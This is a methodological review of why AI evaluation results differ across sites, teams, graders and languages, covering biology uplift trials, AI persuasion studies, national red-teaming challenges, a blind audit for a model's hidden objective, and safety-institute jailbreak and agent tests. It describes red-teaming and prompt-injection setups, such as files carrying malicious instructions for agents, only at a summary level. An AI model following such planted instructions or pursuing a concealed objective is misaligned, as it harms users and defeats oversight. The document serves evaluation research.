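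Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that uplift also depends on the materials participants receive. On a long virology problem, everyone received the key scientific paper. The control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, which shows no sign of uplift. On one of the coding problems, which drew on the same pool of science and engineering participants but supplied no such paper, the control group scored 0.17 and the AI group 0.78. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper removed the literature search, which is where AI would have helped. That is plausible, but the virology problem was unusual in other ways. For example, the team accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

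A third possibility is that participants in both studies got less help from the models than the models could give. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often beat novices who had access to AI. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 0.49 and the novices with AI scored 0.25. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If skill at using AI limits the effect, a site with participants who are more practised with AI could find more uplift with the same models and tasks.

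Ten people answered the questions in six of Zhang and colleagues' eight task sets, which together held 206 questions. With so many questions, the study gives a fairly precise estimate of how AI affected those ten people, but much less information about how it would affect another ten.

### Why a rare outcome hides differences between sites

If five sites had shared the laboratory trial, each would have had about 31 people and, on average, fewer than two of the nine completions across both groups. If everyone had the same 6% chance of finishing, a group of 15 would have no completions about 40% of the time. Both groups at a site would have none about 16% of the time, so the site would have no ratio to report.

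Differences in percentage points can always be calculated, but they would be very noisy, with a standard error of about 8.5 points at each site. If the true effect of AI varied between sites with a standard deviation (τ) of 5 points, nearly as large as the completion rate itself, I² would be about 26%. The usual test for heterogeneity would detect that variation about 13% of the time, compared with a 5% false-alarm rate when there is no variation. With five sites each as large as the original trial, the test would still detect it only about half the time. These figures are rough because the normal approximation behind them works poorly for rare events.

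Running five full trials would also be expensive. A member of the trial team writes in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The writer describes staffing as a bigger obstacle than money.

Completion was rarer than Hong and colleagues had planned for. Their sample size calculation assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

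The low completion rate also limits the gain in percentage points. If AI doubled the odds of completion, the gain would be about 13 points at the planned control rate of 18.8%, but only about 6 at the actual rate of 6.6%.

Outcomes that record partial progress give more precise results because every participant contributes information. Hong and colleagues modelled how far people got through each of four tasks and estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. They also pooled success rates across all five tasks and estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling. Both analyses were exploratory.

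### What practitioners think makes uplift results differ

The 16 researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described many reasons why two careful teams might get different results. Because this is expert testimony rather than measured variance, it cannot show how much of the variation between studies comes from any one cause. The sample was also narrow, since only 16 of the 53 experts invited took part and only one of them worked at an AI company. The interview study is not fully independent of the laboratory trial, because Shen Zhou Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal co-authored both papers. Still, the two biology studies provide a little evidence on several of the suggested causes.

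Control conditions came up often. Some teams give the control group basic internet search, while others provide human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so the measured benefit of an assistant depends on which older tools the control group keeps. Zhang and colleagues' virology problem may be an example, because the supplied paper gave both groups a strong starting point.

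Interviewees also expected results to depend on people's skill at using AI. One predicted that a complete novice would gain little from AI but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that earlier experience with AI changed its effect on the cell culture task (P = 0.12). Participants who used the models more heavily did not clearly do better either. However, a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate difference, and people may use AI more because they are struggling.

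Silent model updates were another worry. One interviewee had noticed the same model refusing more requests than it did when the team began planning its experiment, and the team could no longer get the older version. The model changes in the biology studies were more visible. Hong and colleagues gave their AI group new models as the three companies released them, including GPT-5 in the seventh week. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection, though only 11% of participants used it. Paskov and colleagues argue that a change need not invalidate the comparison with the control group if it reaches everyone in the treated group at once. But the result then applies to a changing set of models over a particular period.

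Contamination occurs when people in the control group use AI anyway. An interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where control patients would probably struggle to get the drug. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged AI use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They considered cheating unlikely because most people on the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. Secret AI use would normally reduce the measured effect, so it is unlikely to explain the large gains they found.

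A more basic recruitment problem is that nobody can recruit actual attackers for a misuse study, so researchers use students or professionals instead. Cost can push a team further from the population it cares about. One interviewee who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. The meaning of "novice" also varies between studies. In one biology study, the novices were mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, while in the other they included English and film graduates as well as people who could program in Python.

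Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. It is unknown whether these changes in opinion affected anyone's performance.

Readers may be unable to check these possible causes. One interviewee complained that developers' reports on their models often omit whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, 3 were not expected to be published. The interviewees suggested remedies, including shared task libraries and fixed model versions, but a reviewer sorting existing uplift studies by design would often lack the necessary information.

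### Pooling seven persuasion studies

Persuasion researchers have published enough experiments to pool. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 effects from 7 studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), and heterogeneity between studies (I²) was 76%.

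Hölbling and colleagues treat the I² of 76% as a sign that persuasiveness depends strongly on context. But large studies push I² up, so τ is a better guide to how much the effects vary. One can estimate τ from I² and the sample sizes. If each study split its participants evenly, the typical sampling variance was about 0.0031, which together with the I² implies a τ of about 0.10 standard deviations. This estimate also reproduces the width of the published confidence interval.

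With that τ, the prediction interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.25, so a new, comparable study could find humans more persuasive by about a fifth of a standard deviation or AI more persuasive by about a quarter. The average near zero is therefore weak evidence that AI and humans are equally persuasive in any particular setting.

The average seems fairly stable. In the appendix to their preprint, Hölbling and colleagues restricted the analysis to peer-reviewed work and got an average of 0.05 and an I² of 74%. Leaving out any single study never made the average significant. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included 8 studies and found an average of 0.01. Two experiments on political chatbots by Chen and colleagues (2025) contribute the most participants, with 8,411 between them, or 48% of the total. With a τ of 0.10, they get only about 24% of the weight,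 because a random-effects model gives large studies less extra weight when τ is high.

The harder question is why the effects vary. Hölbling and colleagues first tested the AI model, the format (a conversation or a single message) and the domain one at a time, and none was significant. They then put all three into one model, which needed five terms because two of the factors have three categories. This model appeared to explain 82% of the variation between effects, and all five terms were significant. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted. Laying out the designs shows how serious the problem is. Each row below is one study, and the last column adds up the model's published coefficients to give the effect it predicts:

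| AI model | Format | Domain | Effects | Participants | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 2 | 600 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3 | Single message | Health | 2 | 1,245 | 0.17 |
| Claude 3 | Conversation | Politics | 2 | 8,411 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4 | Single message | Health | 2 | 734 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3 | Single message | Politics | 2 | 1,608 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3 | Conversation | Other (quiz) | 1 | 708 | −0.07 |
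| GPT-3 | Single message | Other (propaganda) | 1 | 4,116 | −0.10 |

Every study has its own combination of model, format and domain, and the regression has six coefficients, including the intercept, to describe seven combinations. Seven coefficients would reproduce every study's average exactly, whatever caused the differences, and six come close. The study averages could have departed from the model only if the gap between politics and "other" was different for Claude than for GPT-3. Five arbitrary labels for the studies would often have fitted about as well, so the 82% is hardly evidence that these particular factors matter.

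For example, the regression estimates that conversations favour AI by 0.49 standard deviations more than single messages do, but no comparison in the table varies only the format. GPT-4 is the only model that appears in both formats, and the predicted effects of its two studies differ by 0.27. One of those studies was about politics and the other about health, so the regression adds 0.22 for the difference between the two domains. That adjustment comes largely from the two GPT-3 studies, but the one on health asked people how effective the messages seemed, while the one on politics measured their support for policies. Part of the apparent benefit of conversation could therefore come from a difference in survey questions.

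The coefficients are also unstable. GPT-3 looks slightly less persuasive than GPT-4 when the AI model is the only factor in the regression (−0.06), but clearly more persuasive when the other factors are included (0.22). Because GPT-3 is the older and weaker model, the second coefficient more likely reflects other differences between the studies than an advantage in persuasion.

### A newer result, and how much the human opponent matters

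Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found a much clearer result than the meta-analysis. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader. Three of the experiments measured changes in agreement with British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. The comparison group had a non-political chat with an AI, whereas the comparison group in Lin and colleagues' election experiments heard the case for the rival candidate.

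AI beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Humans' effect (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Online workers selected through a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These results do not necessarily conflict with the meta-analysis's average of 0.02. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 30 points, AI's advantage would be between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, near the top of the prediction interval calculated above. That interval also applies only to comparable studies. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and a prompting strategy that earlier research had found to work best, both of which are reasons to expect a larger effect.

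The table also shows how much the AI's measured advantage can depend on which people it is compared with. Two teams could use the same AI, issues and audience, and one would report almost twice the advantage of the other because it recruited ordinary online workers instead of champion debaters. The advantage also depends on the analysis. Over elite debaters, it is 4.6 points when Hackenburg and colleagues pool the AI's results across experiments, but 6.0 points when they use only the AI's results from the experiment with the debaters.

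Limiting the AI to human length and speed had a still larger effect. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues imposed the limits, the AI's advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). They attribute the advantage to the number of factual claims the AI can fit into a conversation. This might help explain the result of the meta-analysis, where 5 of the 12 effects come from single messages of under 200 words. However, those studies also used much older models, so message length is only one possible explanation.

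By comparison, individual human persuaders within a group varied little. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of their true effects at about 0.7 points, and none of 318 individual estimates was higher than the AI's average. The AI's advantage varied more across the ten policy issues, from 3.0 to 9.6 points, though some of that range is sampling error. Separate teams usually choose their own issues, so their results could also differ for this reason, even if their participants were alike.

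Results also depend on when effects are measured. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI with an advantage of 1.5 points. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised donations by 14.7 pence more than professional canvassers did. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the team detected no difference between the two groups.

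## Red-teaming exercises with several teams or countries

Red-teaming exercises usually report outcome levels, not treatment effects. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that altering the procedure, the scoring or the threat model "changes the number without changing the model at all". An exercise with many teams could measure how much the results depend on the participants and their country. Organisers in Singapore and the US have held several such exercises since 2024 but have published no success counts by country or team.

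### The Singapore challenge of 2024

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit, brought together 54 people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in AI models' output. The countries were China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, and most participants were experts in language or culture. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION, in English and in a regional language. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part online.

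Participants flagged responses they thought were biased, and human annotators accepted or rejected each one. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives these totals:

| Part of the challenge | Flagged | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

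The share accepted, which IMDA calls a success rate, measures how often annotators agreed with participants. It is not an attack success rate, because the denominator leaves out every attempt that the participant did not flag. If one model gave a biased response to half of all prompts and another to one in a hundred, both would get the same score as long as participants flagged only the biased responses. In IMDA's exercise, the share accepted was about 60% both in person and online, even though in-person participants produced about 30 accepted responses each in half a day and online participants produced about 6 each over twelve days.

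IMDA interprets the gap between English and the regional languages as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. That is plausible, but part of the gap may come from differences between graders. IMDA staff scored the English responses, while an annotator from each country scored those in its own language. A grader from Singapore could easily miss a stereotype that a Korean or Vietnamese annotator would recognise. The breakdown by type of bias suggests that this mattered. Stereotypes specific to one country, such as those about caste in India, had the lowest acceptance rate in English (44.3%) and the highest in the regional languages (77.3%), while bias about race, religion or ethnicity had the highest rate in English (55.6%) and the lowest in the regional languages (63.8%).

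Practice could have contributed too, because participants were free to reuse prompts from the English part in the regional one. IMDA also acknowledges that the red-teamers' command of each language influenced the result. It names Mandarin and Hindi as exceptions to the weaker performance outside English, and its earlier article on the challenge, *Stress-testing AI* (2025), mentions that some countries found it easier to get harmful responses in English.

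The challenge may have produced better evidence than these totals. In the regional part, participants were told to type the same prompt in English and in their own language, side by side. Comparing the two responses would hold the person and the request constant, and a single bilingual annotator could grade both. IMDA does not publish results for these pairs.

### Why the country results would be hard to compare

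IMDA writes that success rates "varied significantly across countries and languages". It says South Korea, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam had relatively high rates in their regional languages, but gives no figures for any country, regional language or model.

Even with the figures, a ranking of countries would mean little. Before the challenge, each country's participants voted on the kinds of bias that concerned them most. India chose caste, religion and gender, South Korea chose gender, geography and physical appearance, and Vietnam chose geography, gender and age. Everyone then worked on the same four categories and an open one, but used local examples. A high rate in one country could mean that the model's safeguards are poor there, or that the country's stereotypes are common in the model's training text.

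The threshold for harm also varied by country. IMDA recommends setting it to match each country's expectations, which can be hard. In its example, a prompt described a man from the Indian state of Bihar who was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged the answer as lacking regional inclusivity, but IMDA notes that people in India commonly look for a partner from their own region, so penalising the model may be wrong. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, treats the question of who gets to define problematic behaviour as one of the central problems of red-teaming and does not offer a universal definition.

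Local thresholds are the right choice for finding out whether a model offends people in Thailand, but a poor one for finding out whether it is safer there than in Japan. The two countries' rates may each be valid, but the comparison may still lack what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence.

The country samples were also small. The Japanese delegation was six people from five organisations, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). IMDA's figure of about 30 successes per person implies roughly 45 attackers, which would fit five attackers and one annotator from each country. With a single annotator per country, a high success rate could reflect either a lenient annotator or an unsafe model. Each country also tested only three of the four models, chosen partly for their language support.

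Malaysia and Singapore come closest to being two sites of a single study. Both teams worked in Malay, tested the same three models, and named race, religion and socio-economic status as their main concerns. A gap between their rates would still combine differences between attackers with differences between annotators, but most other explanations would be ruled out.

The incentives also affected the results. Participants got three points for succeeding with one prompt, two points for two prompts, one point for three prompts, and no points if they needed more. IMDA reports that 86.1% of successes took a single prompt. One prompt can therefore be enough, but a different scoring system would probably have produced a different percentage.

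### The 2026 challenge

IMDA changed the task for its second challenge in January 2026. More than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak protected data (IMDA, *Challenge Report*, 2026). Each application held a hidden piece of text, and participants scored by submitting it. They had three hours for seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language.

This design removes two of the obstacles to comparing countries. Every team had the same tasks, and a submission either matched the hidden text or did not, so no annotator had to decide what counted as harm. The underlying model still differed between some countries, because IMDA assigned each country one of two. Countries with the same model could have been compared as sites in the English part, where the language was also the same, but IMDA again publishes no rates by country.

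The published rates are successes divided by attempts for four broad classes of attack. In three classes, the rate was higher in regional languages than in English, by 31, 11 and 1 percentage points, and in the fourth it was 11 points lower. IMDA does not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate how much of these gaps chance could explain.

Dividing by attempts also makes the result depend on participants' persistence. IMDA describes a participant who extracted the hidden text from one application on the first attempt in Khmer, but needed 58 attempts with the same request in English. The success rate per attempt is 100% in Khmer and under 2% in English, although the text leaked in both languages. A team that gave up after ten attempts would have recorded the English version as secure. The share of participants who complete each task within a fixed time would be easier to interpret,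 especially if organisers also reported the number of attempts.

### The American exercises

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) compare the designs of the 2024 Singapore challenge and two American exercises from the same autumn. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, which helped to run all three exercises. The paper gives no success counts.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, piloted its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Any adult living in the US could join the online red-teaming, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make applications reveal television spoilers or give harmful food advice or false travel information. These failures were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, the whole pilot covered seven applications from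 five organisations.

The other exercise took place at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Its organisers recruited from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot and divided them into two teams. The teams attacked office software from four companies and assessed how useful NIST's list of AI risks was as a guide for red-teaming. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports around 40 attendees and 139 new ways to bypass safeguards. The full results remain unpublished.

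| | Singapore 2024, in person | Singapore 2026 | ARIA pilot | CAMLIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Experts found through national institutes | Five nominees per institute | Open to US adults | Top scorers from ARIA |
| Approach | Behave like an ordinary user | Extract hidden text, without collaborating | Break the application's rules | Produce failures in six risk categories |
| Incentives | Points for short attempts and variety | Points for speed; token prizes | High scores led to CAMLIS | Not published |
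| Scoring | Human annotators | Match with hidden text | Human annotators | Not published |

These differences could reverse the verdict on the same model. In the ARIA pilot, an application broke its rules if it released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. An application that refused every request would have failed the pilot but passed in Singapore. NIST (2025) warns that the example scores in its report are not comparable across applications, because the tasks differed. Results also depended on the graders. Violations made up 29% of the definite judgments before calibration and 18% of the calibrated ones, though the two sets may not cover the same conversations.

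Comparing CAMLIS with the pilot doesn't show how much skill matters, because both the participants and the targets changed. The CAMLIS participants had outscored hundreds of others in the pilot, but some had probably been lucky, so their pilot scores would exaggerate their advantage in a new exercise.

### Evidence on individual red-teamers

There is some evidence that red-teamers differ widely in skill. Everyone in the 2026 Singapore challenge completed at least one task in each language, but only six people completed every task. Time, language and the assigned model contributed to that spread, so it does not measure skill alone.

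*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) looked at participants' background. Twenty people from stereotyped groups made 82 red-teaming attempts in sessions of about 45 minutes. Of these attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous, so the success rate was 63% if the ambiguous cases count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. The attempts took between 1 and 26 turns, with an average of 6.7. Singapore's 2024 rules, which gave no points after three prompts, would probably have cut many of them short. The figures cover only people from stereotyped groups, so they do not show whether others would have done better or worse.

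Researchers can vary background with fewer resources by simulating it. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) gave an automated attacker different identities and kinds of expertise, which changed both its success rate and the variety of its prompts. The researchers caution that these personas can be stereotypical and are "still far from capturing actual, diverse human expertise". The result gives reason to expect background to matter, but it doesn't measure how much real people differ.

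Automated attacks are more useful for separating the model's effect on results from the red-teamers' effect, because the attacker stays the same in every country. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) used them to test whether models would produce disinformation in several languages and places. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT models had high success rates with little variation. Attacks on Meta's Llama models succeeded less often and varied more between languages, with lower success rates in Spanish than in English. So the effect of language depends on the model, and safeguards are not always weakest outside English. A human exercise could therefore find differences between countries even if the red-teamers in every country were equally skilled.

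### Four teams examining one model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind audit in which four teams searched the same model for a hidden objective without knowing what the objective was. The teams did not all have the same access to the model.

Each team's result in such an audit shows that people with its access, skills and time can find the objective, or that they can miss it. A difference between the teams' results does not show how much access matters, because the teams also differ in members, methods and luck.

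With four teams, even a perfect match between access and success is weak evidence that access affects success. Suppose one team has less access than the others and is the only one to fail. If access made no difference, that team would still be the one to fail one time in four. If two teams have full access and succeed while two have limited access and fail, the equivalent probability is one in six. Four results also give only a rough estimate of how often a typical team would succeed. Three successes out of four are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

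A larger experiment could randomly assign several teams to each level of access. Alternatively, each team could audit several models, with a different level of access each time, so that researchers could compare the same team's results across levels.

Unequal access also affects what a failed audit says about the model. Kaur shows that the evidence from finding nothing depends on two probabilities: the chance that the procedure would report a problem if there is one (q₁), and the chance that it would report one if there is not (q₀). Finding nothing multiplies the odds of a problem by

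(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

For a team with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, this factor is 0.1/0.9, so the odds fall to a ninth of their previous value. If limited access cuts q₁ to 0.2, the factor is 0.8/0.9, and the odds fall by only 11%. Averaging the teams' verdicts would therefore hide an important difference, because two teams can both find nothing while one provides strong reassurance and the other almost none.

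### Success rates and discoveries

Chouldechova and colleagues note that people traditionally used red-teaming to find a system's vulnerabilities and increasingly use it to estimate success rates. The two aims call for different designs and summaries.

To estimate how often attacks succeed, organisers need a defined set of attackers and goals, the same rules for everyone and a count of all attempts, including failures. Both the average across teams and the variation between them matter. A weak team belongs in the average if real attackers include weak ones. Attempts by members of one team tend to resemble each other, so a thousand attempts by five teams provide less information than a thousand by unconnected people.

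When the aim is to discover failures, the important result is the full set of distinct failures found across all teams. If nine teams find the same three minor failures and a tenth finds a dangerous one, the average hardly changes, but the developer has learned of something it needs to fix. Adding a weak team cannot shrink the set of failures found, though it can lower the average success rate. Differences between teams are also useful, because teams with different languages and backgrounds are more likely to look in different places. Kennedy and colleagues treat covering the whole range of possible harms as the main objective of red-teaming, and this is a large part of their case for recruiting from the public.

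A competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute shows how different the two summaries can look, even when both are accurate. Over a month in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to cause 44 kinds of harmful behaviour in 22 models, and 62,000 of them, or about 3.4%, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). That rate may seem reassuring, but The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* draws the opposite lesson from the same competition.

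The number of successes also differs from the number of distinct failures found. If a failure means one kind of behaviour in one model, the competition could have found at most 44 × 22 = 968 failures, and it recorded an average of 64 successes for each. If every new way of causing the behaviour counts as a separate failure, there could be many thousands. Teams need to agree on a definition before they can say how many failures they found or how many they have in common.

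### Estimating how many failures nobody found

The overlap between the failures two teams find can be used to roughly estimate how many failures exist in total. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Suppose team A finds 20 failures and team B finds 15, with 5 in common. The union is 20 + 15 − 5 = 30. Team A found 5 of team B's 15 failures, or one third. If team A also found one third of all failures, then its 20 findings imply a total of

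20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

About 30 failures would therefore remain undiscovered. The CAMLIS organisers could make this calculation if their two teams attacked the same software and kept separate records.

The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. One more shared failure would reduce it to 50, and one fewer would raise it to 75. If the true total were 60 and both assumptions below held, the overlap would fall between 3 and 7 about 89% of the time, giving estimates from 43 to 100.

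The calculation assumes that the teams search independently. Teams that attended the same training or read the same papers will tend to try the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With 10 failures in common instead of 5, the estimate would be only 30. Teams that divide the work between them will have too little overlap, which makes the estimate too high. With 2 in common, it would be 150. The 2026 Singapore challenge banned collaboration, which helps keep the searches independent, but it also gave all participants the same training in possible attacks, which lowers the estimate.

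The formula also assumes all failures are equally easy to find. Usually some are obvious, and both teams find those. Imagine a model with 10 easy failures and 240 hard ones. Team A finds 8 of the easy failures and 12 of the hard ones, and team B finds 6 and 9, so their totals are again 20 and 15. If they search independently, they will share on average 8 × 6 / 10 = 4.8 easy failures and 12 × 9 / 240 = 0.45 hard ones, or about 5 altogether. The formula still gives about 60, but the true total is 250. Most of the failures it misses are hard ones, which a skilled attacker might eventually find.

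The estimate for two similar teams is therefore better read as a rough minimum. For teams from different countries, the estimate can be too high, because failures that one team finds easily may be nearly impossible for the other to find. A Thai team and a Korean team, each working in its own language, might find 20 and 15 failures with only one in common. The formula would give an estimate of 300 failures in total, but the overlap might be small only because the teams searched different parts of the model's behaviour.

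## Institutes repeating the same test and graders scoring the same answers

Red-teamers choose their own attacks, so two teams can get different results because they tried different things. Government AI safety institutes have also run joint tests that have no participants and mostly use fixed prompts. An institute gives a model a set list of questions or tasks, and a person or another model grades the output. If two institutes get different results from the same model and prompts, the cause must be the procedure, the grading or randomness in the model's output. Results from a study with participants can vary between sites for all these reasons, and also because the participants differ.

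The institutes belong to an international network that has held three joint exercises since 2024. Outside assessments of one company's models may not repeat the same test. For example, the four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) have different scopes, so their findings are not repeated measurements.

### Three institutes testing one model

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The results appear in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

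| Percentage score | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before correction | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 3.4 |
| Maths, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 4.7 |

The institutes thought they were running nearly the same test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. Yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the US score, which had a margin of only 0.5. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's answers and the way the software extracted the final answer. Correcting these raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

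An uplift study could easily have the same problem. If the chat software at one site cut the model's answers short, participants there would get less help, even though every site followed the same written protocol.

On the reading test, SQuAD2.0, the institutes chose different prompts on purpose. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples. Singapore added four examples and scored 4.2 points higher. The US gave no examples but asked for step-by-step reasoning and wrote detailed instructions tuned to the test, and it scored 9.4 points higher than the UK. (The US changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.)

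Some settings matter less. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, in which institutes varied one setting at a time while two models attempted hacking challenges. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the output lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. The choice of challenge set had the largest effect. Institutes need to record even settings that look trivial, because a setting that hardly matters for one model and task can matter a great deal for another.

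### Ten languages and their graders

The second exercise covered ten languages and more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in every language. Institutes with speakers of each language then judged whether the responses were acceptable. The prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which here meant attempts to override the model's instructions.

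On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language was within roughly 10 to 15 points of English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. When Japan's institute ran the tests itself, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, they succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

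Some of the gaps between languages may come from the translations. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a neutral word for copying. Such a change can make a request look more innocent to the model and the grader.

Graders are another possible cause, because each language had its own. Vij and colleagues find that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the responses. They call this encouraging, but the figure can understate the graders' effect on the net gap between languages, because real differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. In the Korean jailbreaking results, the models' responses really differed in 127 cases. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of these and only in English in 29, a net difference of 69. Graders caused the mismatch in 19 further cases, and all 19 made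 Korean look worse. If the two sets of cases don't overlap, graders caused 13% of the mismatches (19 of 146) but 22% of the net gap (19 of 88).

When graders disagreed, it was often about what should count as a failure by the model. Asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, a model gave similar answers in English and French. The English grader thought the answer too vague to act on, while the French grader thought it detailed enough to help. When a model repeated a password from the prompt, apparently by accident, the Mandarin grader counted it as a successful attack and the English grader did not.

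Local law can also change the right grade. A Canadian team graded the Cantonese responses, and one prompt relied on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* being under copyright. The copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request did not test for misuse there.

Even graders working in the same language disagreed. Four Korean reviewers differed significantly on several responses, and individual reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledges in its early summary of the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), that grading remained subjective despite detailed guides and long discussions of the criteria.

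### Where human and model graders disagreed

A model also graded every response in the second exercise. Its grades differed from the human graders' most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including English, the rate was 5% or lower. Jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that included it, and privacy caused the most in English. A typical disagreement was over a response that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, which the model often graded as acceptable.

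Some of these percentages may not measure disagreement about safety, because the graders also recorded whether each response was a refusal. The French team reports about 3% disagreement on acceptability but 8% on refusals for two of the three sets of prompts, so the French figure of 8.3% may mostly reflect disagreement about what counts as a refusal.

### Agents in nine languages

In the third exercise, held in 2025, the models acted as agents with access to simulated tools such as email and banking software. Seah and colleagues tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud or with obtaining private data. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. The rest were ordinary requests in which the agent could leak sensitive information by mistake.

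An agent passed by refusing the first kind of task, not following the hidden instruction in the second, and handling the third safely. The human graders' pass rates were:

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Japanese | 52% | 25% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin | 39% | 27% |
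| Telugu | 33% | 14% |

The Japanese and Mandarin rates are averages across task types, and the Telugu rates are the lowest values in the published ranges. All the rates are approximate. With 156 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 points for Model A and 7 for Model B.

Model A beat Model B in every language, by 12 to 33 points. This comparison is fairly reliable because the same institute graded both models in each language, but comparisons between languages are much less reliable.

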